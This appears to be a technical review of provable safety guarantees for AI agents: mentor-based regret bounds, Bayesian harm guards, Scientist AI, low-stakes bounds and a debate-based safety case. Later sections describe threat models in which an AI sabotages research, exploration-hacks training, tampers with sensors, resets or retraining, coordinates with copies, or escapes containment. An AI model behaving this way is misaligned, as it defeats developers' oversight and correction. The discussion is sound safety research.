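Regret bounds of this kind limit early disasters more tightly than late ones. Suppose a theorem caps the controller's expected regret at 9,000 over a million minutes, and the mentor earns a reward of 0.9 every minute, the most anyone can earn. A release in the first minute loses 900,000 in reward, so its probability can be at most 1%, and the probability of a release in the first half of the run can be at most 2%. But a release in the last 10,000 minutes loses no more than 9,000, so the cap allows the controller to cause one in every run.

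Asymptotic optimality puts no limit on what happens in the first million minutes, whereas the bound on the product of payoffs gives every step equal weight. A regret of 0.01 means the agent is at most one percentage point more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe at some point in the run.

For short runs, however, the bounds may be too weak to use. With n, d, L and C all equal to 1 in the Littlestone case, the MDP bound for a million steps is about 437,000, which allows a 49% chance of a release in the first minute. That figure falls to about 3% only after 10^12 steps. With ten numbers per state, the bound for a million steps is 7.4 million, more than the total reward available. These figures are illustrative, because the theorem doesn't specify C. Plaut and colleagues describe their rates as "only barely sublinear" for large n and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples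 could improve them.

### Mentee and general environments

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to dangerous exploration, works in every computable environment. It has a prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. Like Inq, it ties exploration to the information it expects to gain, but it explores by letting the mentor act. Its probability of deferring adds up terms for mentored stretches of every length m, including stretches that began up to m − 1 steps ago. Each term is

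(1/(m²(m+1))) · min{1, (η/m) · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. When it doesn't defer, Mentee follows the policy with the highest expected reward on its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if Mentee has a bounded horizon, then with probability 1 its chance of deferring to the mentor tends to zero and its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. The reasons are much the same as for Inq. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, and would detect whether its own policy was doing worse.

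Like asymptotic optimality, both results concern only the limit. The second also compares values from the history Mentee has reached, so a release in the first minute does not violate it. The restart construction works here too, as long as the mentor's later behavior still fits one of the candidate policies.

Mentee may not ask its mentor even at the first step. No stretches have begun earlier, so its probability of deferring is at most the sum of 1/(m²(m+1)) over all m, which is about 64%. The rest of the time, it acts on its prior alone. If that prior favors opening the vent, the controller opens it in the first minute with a probability of at least 35%. Cohen and colleagues say the agent's overall safety is not guaranteed. Only its exploration is safe, and it could still destroy itself by generalizing badly when it chooses its own actions.

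They tested an approximate version on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward, on average over 20 simulations, than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

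The other agents explored until they fell into traps. They had no mentor, so the comparison mainly shows how valuable the mentor's knowledge was. Mentee's advantage over the mentor is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn from someone who is safe but not very good at the task. Every agent in the test started with a model suited to the grid and planned only six moves ahead, so the experiment gives little evidence of how Mentee would behave with the prior over all computable environments that the theorems use.

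### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may be too expensive, or unavailable when the agent starts work. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount. Unlike a KWIK learner that says "I don't know", an agent that abstains does not find out what committing would have earned.

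The agent knows that committing is beneficial at one point, the origin, which represents the situations its policy was trained for. It also knows a constant L such that the reward for committing changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary if the average distance from the origin is infinite, because there is then a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret. Caution isn't enough if every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of steps. One attempt could lose about LT, and never trying could give up a reward of 1 at every step, so no algorithm can keep its regret sublinear.

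Their algorithm always abstains at inputs farther from the origin than about ln T. It divides the region inside that distance into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there is harmful. The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ now measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the price of abstaining at distant inputs. If the probability of a distance above r is 1/r, the agent abstains in about 72,000 of a million steps.

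For a million steps, the trusted distance is 13.8, so the agent can lose at most about 14L on its first commitment. That limit is only as reliable as the designer's value for L. The regret bound, however, is weak at this length. For n = 1, with the first bracket and the constants set to 1, its first term is 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss. They suggest traps in MDPs as a better model of permanent damage. Doing nothing also has to be safe, which is a problem in the plant. A controller that keeps the vent shut whenever it is unsure will also keep it shut during an unfamiliar power cut.

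### Mentors who err or cannot show what to do

Every guarantee that relies on a mentor is limited by the mentor's own safety. Suppose a human operator has a one in ten million chance of causing a release in any minute. Over a million minutes, the chance of at least one release is about 9.5%, and a controller with zero regret relative to that operator runs the same risk. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They add that because their bounds include rates, one can still work out how quickly the agent becomes unsafe when the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe.

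Kosoy's assumption is stricter, since the advisor must never take a catastrophic action. People who usually choose good actions but have some small probability of taking any possible action do not meet it. If the agent delegated 10,000 times to the operator above, the direct risk would be only 0.1%. But the agent adds an action to its list after seeing the operator take it once. If the operator once does something with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a release, and no release follows, the agent may then do it every day.

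The assumptions have become weaker over time. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy required less skill from the advisor and allowed "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, though the advisor must avoid leading the agent into them. Kosoy expects similar results for a much larger class of environments, including ones with infinitely many states or states the agent can only partly observe, but not for arbitrary environments. Kosoy left open exactly which assumptions those results would need.

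Asking a mentor does not help if the agent has to do something that no mentor would ever do. Kosoy's agent can combine good actions that its advisor takes only occasionally, but it never takes an action that the advisor has not shown it. Mentee can take such actions, which Cohen and colleagues count among its advantages over agents that only imitate. They also considered having a person veto dangerous actions as they arise, which would leave the agent freer to find its own methods. They consider this the better solution if the person can recognize the danger in time. But they believe that in many complex environments, a mentor would avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and would not recognize the danger if an agent proposed them.

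## Bounds on the probability of harm at every step

In his 2019 post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen used cosmic rays to argue that nobody can claim with probability 1 that an agent will never do harm. He had just proved that an agent he had designed was "asymptotically benign" with probability 1, and he asked whether designers could aim for anything stronger. A commenter suggested accepting a small probability of failure, δ. Later work does this for a guard, a program that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the risky ones. The guarantee holds from the first step onwards, but the guard may at first block nearly everything.

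### Safe eventually, at each step, or throughout

Cohen's agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic AI"), works in a sealed room with a human operator. Its reward stops when the door opens, so it should have no reason to influence anything outside. But its model of the world may be wrong at first, and a wrong model can make a harmful plan look rewarding. When the agent carries out such a plan, the reward differs from the prediction and the model loses credibility, so this can happen only a finite number of times. Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter that the theorem "allows for arbitrarily bad behavior early on". He added that the reasoning in the proof may still lead us to expect good early behavior.

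BoMAI is guaranteed to be safe eventually, meaning that with probability 1 there is a step after which it does no harm. An agent is safe at each step if the probability of harm at any given step is at most some small ε, and safe throughout if the probability of harm anywhere in the run is at most some small δ.

Safety at each step is much weaker than safety throughout, because small risks add up over a long run. Keeping the risk at each decision below one in 100 million is enough to keep the chance of a release below 1% over the plant controller's million decisions. Safety throughout doesn't imply safety eventually, because in the fraction δ of runs where the guarantee fails, the agent may do harm forever.

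Cohen's cosmic ray example shows that the chance of harm can be tiny at every step without the agent being safe in the limit. Suppose that 100 particular bit flips would always convince the agent that people are better off dead, and each has a one in a thousand chance of occurring at any step. The chance of all 100 occurring is 10^(−300) at each step and at most 10^(−294) over a million steps. But if the flips at different steps are independent, the agent will be deceived infinitely often in an infinite run, so it never becomes safe. One commenter expected that an agent with a longer record would need more misleading data to change its mind. If deceiving it takes one more bit flip at each successive step, the probabilities for the whole infinite run add up to barely more than 10^(−300). Cohen's belief that the agent would be safe in the limit depends on something like this being true.

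The PAC bound another commenter proposed would not ensure safety at every step, because a bound that takes effect at step T still allows a release before T. Another reply pointed out that delegative reinforcement learning already had a non-asymptotic guarantee.

### When the data are independent

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guard that works from a possibly infinite list of theories. Each theory gives probabilities for future observations and for harm after any proposed action. Each theory also has a prior probability, which the guard updates to a posterior probability by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The guard blocks an action if its estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a threshold C.

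Bengio and colleagues' guards estimate the probability of harm using a pessimistic theory that is still plausible, instead of averaging over all theories weighted by their posteriors. The average can be too low when the true theory has a small posterior, which they compare to a committee outvoting the one member who is right. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1% and predicts that opening the vent is certain to do harm, while all the others predict no harm. The average is 1%, so a guard that used it with a 5% threshold would let the vent open.

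In their simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory is on the list with a positive prior, and no two theories predict the same distribution. A 1949 theorem by the mathematician J. L. Doob then implies that the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 with probability 1. So there is a step N from which the true theory, τ*, always has the highest posterior. Write p for a theory's posterior and h for its estimate of harm. The guard uses the theory τ′ with the largest product p · h. From step N onwards,

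p(τ*) · h(τ′) ≥ p(τ′) · h(τ′) ≥ p(τ*) · h(τ*).

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by p(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*), so the guard no longer underestimates the risk.

This guarantee gives no rate of convergence, because N depends on the true theory and on the particular run. Suppose there are two theories about the plant. The false one starts with probability 99.9%, predicts that a certain alarm sounds in 1.01% of minutes, and puts the risk of harm from opening the vent at 1%. The true one starts with probability 0.1% and predicts that the alarm sounds in 1% of minutes and that opening the vent is certain to cause harm. The guard compares 0.999 × 0.01 with 0.001 × 1, so it uses the false theory and estimates the risk at 1%. The alarm data will eventually correct this, but slowly, because the two theories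 predict almost the same alarm rate. The guard takes about 4.6 million minutes on average to first use the true theory, but the owners retire the controller after one million. Bengio and colleagues note that rates are possible under further assumptions about the theories.

### Why the true theory keeps some of its probability

Real observations depend on one another and on what the agent does. To allow for this, Bengio and colleagues let each theory give probabilities to whole infinite sequences of observations. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

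posterior of the true theory ≥ δ · (its prior), at every step.

To prove this, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Here p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the average of the probabilities that all the theories gave to it, weighted by their current posteriors. Since the observations really do occur with the probabilities p(z), the expected value of this factor is

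Σ p(z) · m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1,

where the sums cover every z that the true theory considers possible. So W never rises on average. For example, suppose two theories each have a posterior of 50%, the true one gives an alarm a probability of 50%, and the other gives it 90%. W starts at 2, and m is 70% for an alarm and 30% for silence. W becomes 2.8 after an alarm and 1.2 after silence, and the average of these is 2.

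Bengio and colleagues then treat W as the price of a stock. Suppose W had a probability above δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Someone who bought the stock at the start and sold it at that point would multiply their money by 1/δ with probability above δ, making a profit on average. That is impossible if the price never rises on average, so the probability is at most δ. This result, Ville's inequality, proves the bound because W reaches 1/δ times its starting value exactly when the posterior falls to δ times the prior.

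If the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the floor is 0.00001. There is at least a 99% chance that its posterior never falls below this floor, even in an infinite run.

In general, the floor can't be much higher. In Bengio and colleagues' example, there are two theories and each observation is 0 or 1. The first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under the other. Under both, every later observation is a fair coin toss. With the same prior and δ as before, there is a 1% chance that the first observation is 1. The posterior of the true theory then drops to about 0.00001 and stays there, because no later observation distinguishes the theories.

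### A guard that assumes the worst

The guard can use the floor without identifying the true theory. It takes the highest estimate of harm among all theories with a posterior of at least 0.00001. With probability at least 99%, the true theory is in this group at every step, and the guard therefore never underestimates the risk of any action.

Bengio and colleagues' own rule includes slightly more theories. It ranks them by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guarantee holds if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. They also give a cruder bound, which divides the largest product of posterior and estimated harm by the floor. With a floor of 0.00001, a theory with a posterior of 50% and a harm estimate of one in 50,000 is enough to raise that bound to 1, which is uninformative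 because no probability can exceed 1.

The threshold C limits the risk of each action the guard allows, but not the risk of the whole run. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 steps is about 93%. Over T decisions, the total probability of harm is at most

δ + T · C.

For the plant, setting δ to 1% and C to one in 100 million limits the probability of harm over a million decisions to 2%. But the guard then blocks any action whose risk is one in 50 million under even one theory above the floor.

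### A useless start in place of a dangerous one

Before any data arrive, each theory's posterior probability equals its prior, and up to 100,000 theories can have a posterior of at least 0.00001. The guard blocks any action that is too risky under any one of them.

Suppose normal running is safe, and the theory that predicts this has a prior of 1/2. For each whole number K, another theory, with a prior of 1/(2K(K + 1)), predicts that the plant will blow up if it is running in minute K. With δ = 1%, the floor is 0.005, and the guard keeps the plant shut for the first 9 minutes. With δ = 0.001%, it keeps the plant shut for the first 315 minutes. In this example, cutting the probability of failure by a factor of 1,000 makes the initial shutdown 35 times as long.

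The shutdown can also be permanent. Suppose a theory with a prior of 0.001 predicts that the plant will blow up the first time anyone runs it. The guard keeps the plant shut and nothing happens, as every theory predicts for a shut plant. The theory's posterior therefore stays at 0.001, above the floor of 0.00001, and the guard never allows the one test that could refute it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may class harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data there is, and they leave open how to limit this problem. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. One day of running the plant under a human operator would refute this theory, but the operator must already know that running it is safe.

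To set the floor, the designers also need a lower limit on the prior of the true theory. Under Solomonoff's prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a prior of about 10^(−301). If the floor is low enough to include that theory, the guard also has to consider a vast number of others, including many absurd ones that happen to fit the data.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten random 0s and 1s, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. The average reward from an arm is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and each payout also includes random noise. The 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists serve as the theories, and all have the same prior. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm.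 This imitates situations where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The agent favors arms that it expects to pay well. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guard rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at each of several values of C and compared four kinds of guard:

- A guard that knows the true theory almost never let the machine explode when C was small enough. At C = 0.1 explosions were common, as the 93% calculation suggests.
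- A guard that averages over the theories had no explosions at small C and many at larger C. It generally earned less than the guard that knows the truth.
- The cautious guard for dependent data rarely rejected an arm when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0 it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as averaging.
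- The guard designed for independent data, whose assumptions this test violates, was about as restrictive as the cautious guard with a low α.

With a prior of 1/1,024 for each theory, the theorem gives a 99% guarantee only if α is below about 0.00001, and no guarantee once α is above 0.001. In a separate test where the agent picked arms at random, the guard with larger values of α overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, it usually underestimated the risk when α was large. The good overall results came from less dangerous arms, so they give little reason to trust a large α.

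The test favored the guards because the true theory was always on a short list, so their near-total blocking at low α is a bad sign for larger problems.

### What the bounds assume

The theorems cover only cases where the true theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give a counterexample for other cases, in which a coin is fair but one theory says it favors heads and the other says it favors tails by the same amount. The evidence for one theory over the other follows a random walk, so the posterior of each comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. A guard that used these theories would assign almost all its probability to one false theory and later to the other. Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will require only partial explanations of the data rather than a single theory that models everything correctly.

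Someone also has to define harm, and observations may not reveal it reliably. Suppose one theory predicts when a release happens and another predicts when the plant's sensor records one. As long as the sensor works, the two predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. If the controller disables the sensor, the data will favor the theory about recordings. A cautious guard can prevent this with high probability if the true theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm and α is small enough to keep both theories in the group. The guard then has reason to block the first attempt, before any false record exists.

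In practice a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors. An error of 0.001 is a hundred times the floor in the example above, so it could easily remove the true theory from the group. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to stop an agent from learning to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and can serve as a guard for other AI systems. As a guard, it blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. It can also reject questions whose premise has a probability close to zero, because its estimates become unreliable in those cases.

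Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a safety argument for this system's predictor. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guard withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guard, using it would raise the odds of harm above a set limit. The theorem states that at every step of training,

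probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

Both quantities refer to groups of predictors with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short because a share below the bound in every group is also below it overall.

The bound applies from the first training step, but its value depends on two numbers that Bengio and colleagues concede nobody can compute directly in practice. They argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor needs many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward it for making them. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors and the errors are independent,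 the share that makes all of them is 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, and in practice the errors may well be related. A single false belief, such as that a certain kind of reply is harmless, could produce thousands of them at once.

The 2024 theorem bounds the risk under the true theory, whereas the 2026 theorem measures danger by the posterior that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the training data. If those data contain no sign of a hazard, the theorem gives no protection against it. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the trained predictor converges to that posterior, but they give no rate. As in the earlier work, limiting the risk of each answer doesn't limit the risk of the whole run, so they require a separate check that many acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. One option they mention is to divide a fixed amount of total risk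 among the answers.

Their argument leaves out harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. One such mistake can open the plant's vent in the first minute.

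## Low-stakes deployment with continued training

If a single mistake can do irreparable damage, a guarantee that allows even one mistake may be useless. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed setting this difficulty aside and first studying settings where a small number of decisions can't matter much, so only a system's average behavior over a long period does. If developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces in deployment, its mistakes do little damage before training corrects them.

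### The bound and what it allows

Suppose a system makes T decisions. For any decision y at step t, imagine that the system makes it and that an aligned model, one that does what its developers want, makes every later decision. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility in that case. Christiano's bound uses two more quantities:

- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of one decision can make to U_t.
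- k is the delay before retraining, so the system can learn from everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility at most C·ρ·k·√T below an aligned model's, for some constant C. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) later used this idea to argue for the safety of a particular kind of AI system.

Set C to 1, T to a million and ρ to one millionth of all the value at stake. The permitted loss, as a share of that value, is then

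0.000001 · k · 1,000 = k/1,000.

With k = 10 the system loses at most 1%. With k = 1,000 the bound allows it to lose everything.

The plant controller doesn't meet the low-stakes condition while it can open the vent. No later model can undo a release, so ρ is nearly all the value at stake, and the bound is about a thousand times that value even with k = 1. If the engineers disconnect the vent and let the controller choose only the pressure, within a range that cannot damage anything, a bad decision loses at most one minute's output, a millionth of the total. The bound is then 1% if they can retrain the controller within 10 minutes, and 100% if retraining takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

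When value is spread evenly over the decisions like this, the permitted share is k/√T for a run of T decisions. The bound therefore rules nothing out until T exceeds k², which is 100 decisions for k = 10 and a million for k = 1,000. Like other regret bounds, it also doesn't restrict when the losses occur. With k = 10, the first 10,000 of the controller's million decisions could all be worthless. The owners can accept this only because none of those decisions does lasting damage.

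### Adding up the loss from each decision

The argument for the bound compares the actual system with the aligned model one decision at a time. Let V_t be the expected total utility if the actual system makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. V_0 is then the aligned model's utility, V_T is the actual system's, and

V_0 − V_T = (V_0 − V_1) + (V_1 − V_2) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T).

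The two runs in each bracket have the same past and the same aligned future. They differ only in who makes decision t, so the bracket equals U_t(aligned decision) − U_t(actual decision), which is at most ρ. This step holds for any system, but by itself it only limits the total loss to ρT, and in the plant a loss of ρT would be a loss of everything.

To get from T down to √T, the system has to learn, and here the proof needs convex losses. A loss function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Let w_t be the model's parameters at step t, w* those of the aligned model, and g_t the gradient of the loss at w_t. Suppose the parameters stay in a convex region of diameter D and no gradient is longer than G. Convexity gives

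loss at w_t − loss at w* ≤ g_t · (w_t − w*).

Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step, of size η, against the gradient. This changes the squared distance to w* by at most η²G² − 2η·g_t·(w_t − w*). A step on which the model does much worse than w* therefore brings it closer to w*. Rearranging and adding up over T steps, and using the fact that the squared distance can fall by at most D² in total, gives

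total excess loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 = DG√T, for η = D/(G√T).

The loss can vary by at most DG over the region, so DG plays the role of ρ. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version of this theorem, which uses steps that shrink as 1/√t, so T doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The bound is 1.5·DG·√T even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the parameters. In the convex case, k copies of the learner can also handle a delay of k by taking turns. Each copy makes T/k decisions, and their excess losses add up to at most 1.5·DG·√(kT), which grows more slowly with k than Christiano's target.

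The bound is a conjecture for neural networks because their loss is not a convex function of their weights. The first inequality can therefore fail, and a gradient step may lead away from the aligned model. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold anyway. The experiments he knew of fitted the theory, and he thinks the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, since obstacles to training would hurt aligned and misaligned models alike. Anyone who proposes an alignment method also has to show that the aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. These reasons are sensible, but they don't give the constant C needed to calculate the loss a real system might incur.

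The argument also assumes that developers can compute U_t exactly. Often they can't, because some effects of a decision appear only years later, or because the system's work is too complicated for a person to judge.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), address the second of these problems. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by falsifying results. Developers send questions to an offline data center, where the agent does one to two weeks of human work in about 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. Another copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code,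 and it needs its own safety argument.

The agent's training signal comes from debate. One AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a judge, either a person or a model that imitates one, decides who is right. The debaters can narrow a large question to a small disputed point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long piece of code whose correctness depends on which version of a library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

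Developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by adopting any other policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below some slightly larger ε during deployment.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

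Buhl and colleagues suggest that a version of the argument with continuous losses could have a regret bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The second term allows for an imperfect training signal, since each of the ε′T wrong decisions might lose ρ. With the earlier numbers, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, each term is 1% of the value at stake. If that value grows in proportion to T while ρ stays fixed, the first term's share shrinks as training continues, but the second's stays at 1%. Low stakes are essential because if 1,000 bad decisions could destroy everything, ρ would be a thousandth of the value at stake, and the second term alone would be ten times that value.

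Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch, but they are hopeful that better techniques could make it much stronger.

### What "asymptotic guarantee" means here

Buhl and colleagues call the first part of the argument an "asymptotic guarantee", by which they mean an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. A logical inductor's guarantee, by contrast, concerns what happens as time goes on. Developers can rely on Buhl and colleagues' version without predicting when training will succeed, but they do need to recognize when it has.

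Resolution, a research organization launched in 2026 whose founding team includes two of the sketch's authors, uses "asymptotic guarantee" in a sense closer to the older one. It means an assurance that the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low when training time, data and similar quantities are "sufficiently large". Resolution says that no such guarantee exists for neural networks and that it does not aim to prove one, but it hopes to prove guarantees under explicit assumptions about training. Unless such a theorem also specifies how large is sufficient, it has the same gap as any guarantee that gives no rate of convergence.

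A flat learning curve is poor evidence of equilibrium, because a model might deliberately avoid high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater could always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and acknowledge that nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. One of their ideas is to hold the first debater fixed and give the second extra training. If the first debater's reward doesn't fall much, they would count this as evidence that the first debater was not exploration hacking.

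A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* doubted that this could work in the worst case. They said a full solution would have to make a model reveal anything it knew that people could verify, even a password that no search would find, and they thought this nearly as hard as alignment itself. Their second objection applies even to a model that hides nothing. They expected that more training would always make the debaters somewhat better, so developers wouldn't know when they had reached a good enough equilibrium.

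### The debate theorem

Most of the later progress concerns the second claim. In ordinary recursive debate, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose the debaters are asked whether the product of two huge primes is itself prime. Both can use a quick test to learn that it isn't. One debater still claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that each interval contains none. One of these statements is false, but the opponent can't say which without factoring the number.

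The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids this. A prover breaks its claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover can gain only by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can tell which part is flawed, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the parts, and the prover can't gain.

Their theorem assumes that some available prover can answer every part correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability s if, whenever each part has a probability of at most e of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most s·e. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, for example, the claim that most of them do has a stability of 4. For arguments broken down to depth d, the prover's answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε in every equilibrium that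 is accurate to within

ε/s^(d+1).

With ε = 1%, s = 4 and depth d = 3, training must bring each debater within 0.00004 of its best payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each of the two assumptions may fail on at most about one question in 25,600. Meeting these conditions guarantees only that 95% of answers are right. At depth 10, the payoff tolerance falls to about two billionths.

The proof uses gradient descent and the convex regret bound above to show that a good enough estimator exists. But each step needs the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is a separate question, which falls under the first of the four claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected an error in the main theorem of their earlier preprint, whose definition of stability didn't work. The July 2026 version still concludes that the full safety case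 "has a lot more holes to fill".

When stability fails, the protocol becomes less useful rather than less safe, because it rejects arguments that depend on many delicate steps. A system trained this way might therefore be unable to defend a correct but intricate answer.

### Keeping the error rate down after release

A model may behave well in training and worse in use, either because it faces new kinds of questions or because its good behavior was a pretense. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the model throughout deployment. Developers use debates to assess every answer and action, and retrain the model every k steps with the same reward. Misbehavior found through debate therefore still lowers the model's reward.

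This works only if the reward is also accurate on the new questions. If human judges share a bias about some new topic, retraining teaches the model to exploit it. A post on Redwood Research's blog, written with Westover and Khandelwal, raises a further worry, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes, even if developers select each change for apparent alignment using fixed but unreliable measures. The post compares alignment to the heat in a warm pot, which leaks away unless someone adds energy. The analogy doesn't prove the hypothesis, but the hypothesis identifies a risk that the convex theorem excludes by assuming an accurate loss.

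In its research agenda, UK AISI expects to combine asymptotic guarantees with other evidence, such as tests of a model's behavior and studies of its internal workings. That seems wise, because a failure of the training signal could invalidate both the second and third claims.

### Small harms and coordinated errors

The total harm can be large even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. The situation could still get worse piece by piece if people understood none of the pieces.

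Suppose that running the plant slightly too hot increases output but uses up one 500,000th of a pressure vessel's life each minute, and that the plant cannot run without the vessel. Each decision to run hot destroys only about a millionth of the plant's total value, but together these decisions make the vessel fail halfway through the controller's million decisions. A perfect objective would penalize the controller for the wear immediately, but one that measures only output would reward running hot, and every round of retraining would reinforce this behavior.

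In research, the equivalent is a series of papers that contain no false statements but leave readers with a slightly wrong impression. Buhl and colleagues concede that debates about whether a paper is true might miss this.

Errors can also occur together. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and they want to show that the agent cannot take that many in one run. As a worst case, they treat every error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. But an average error rate gives little information about how errors cluster. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and Z is 50, so the agent makes an average of 10 errors per run. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in one run is below one in 10^18. If the agent instead makes 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others, the error rate is the same, but sabotage succeeds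 in 20% of runs.

Independence matters just as much for the final check, in which a paper must pass several debates. If a false claim has a 10% chance of passing each debate, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five independent ones. But a claim that exploits a bias that every judge shares could pass all five every time.

Resetting the data center is meant to keep errors from accumulating across runs. At 10 errors per run, five runs that could build on one another would together reach Z even with no clustering. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Continued training could also reduce Z by making the agent more capable.

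### When containment fails

The value of ρ depends on how well the agent is contained. Inside an offline data center, a single bad action may spoil an experiment. An agent that escapes could do far more harm with one action, and the developers could no longer reset or retrain it. The low-stakes bound would then no longer apply.

Buhl and colleagues list three ways the agent could cause serious harm: sabotaging research, hiding malicious code in its output, and escaping from the data center. They work out the argument only for research sabotage. In the forum discussion, one of the UK AISI authors called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch and said the paper underemphasizes the possibility that the deployment set-up won't be upheld. For example, the agent might persuade people to relax the rules or tamper with its own retraining inside the data center.

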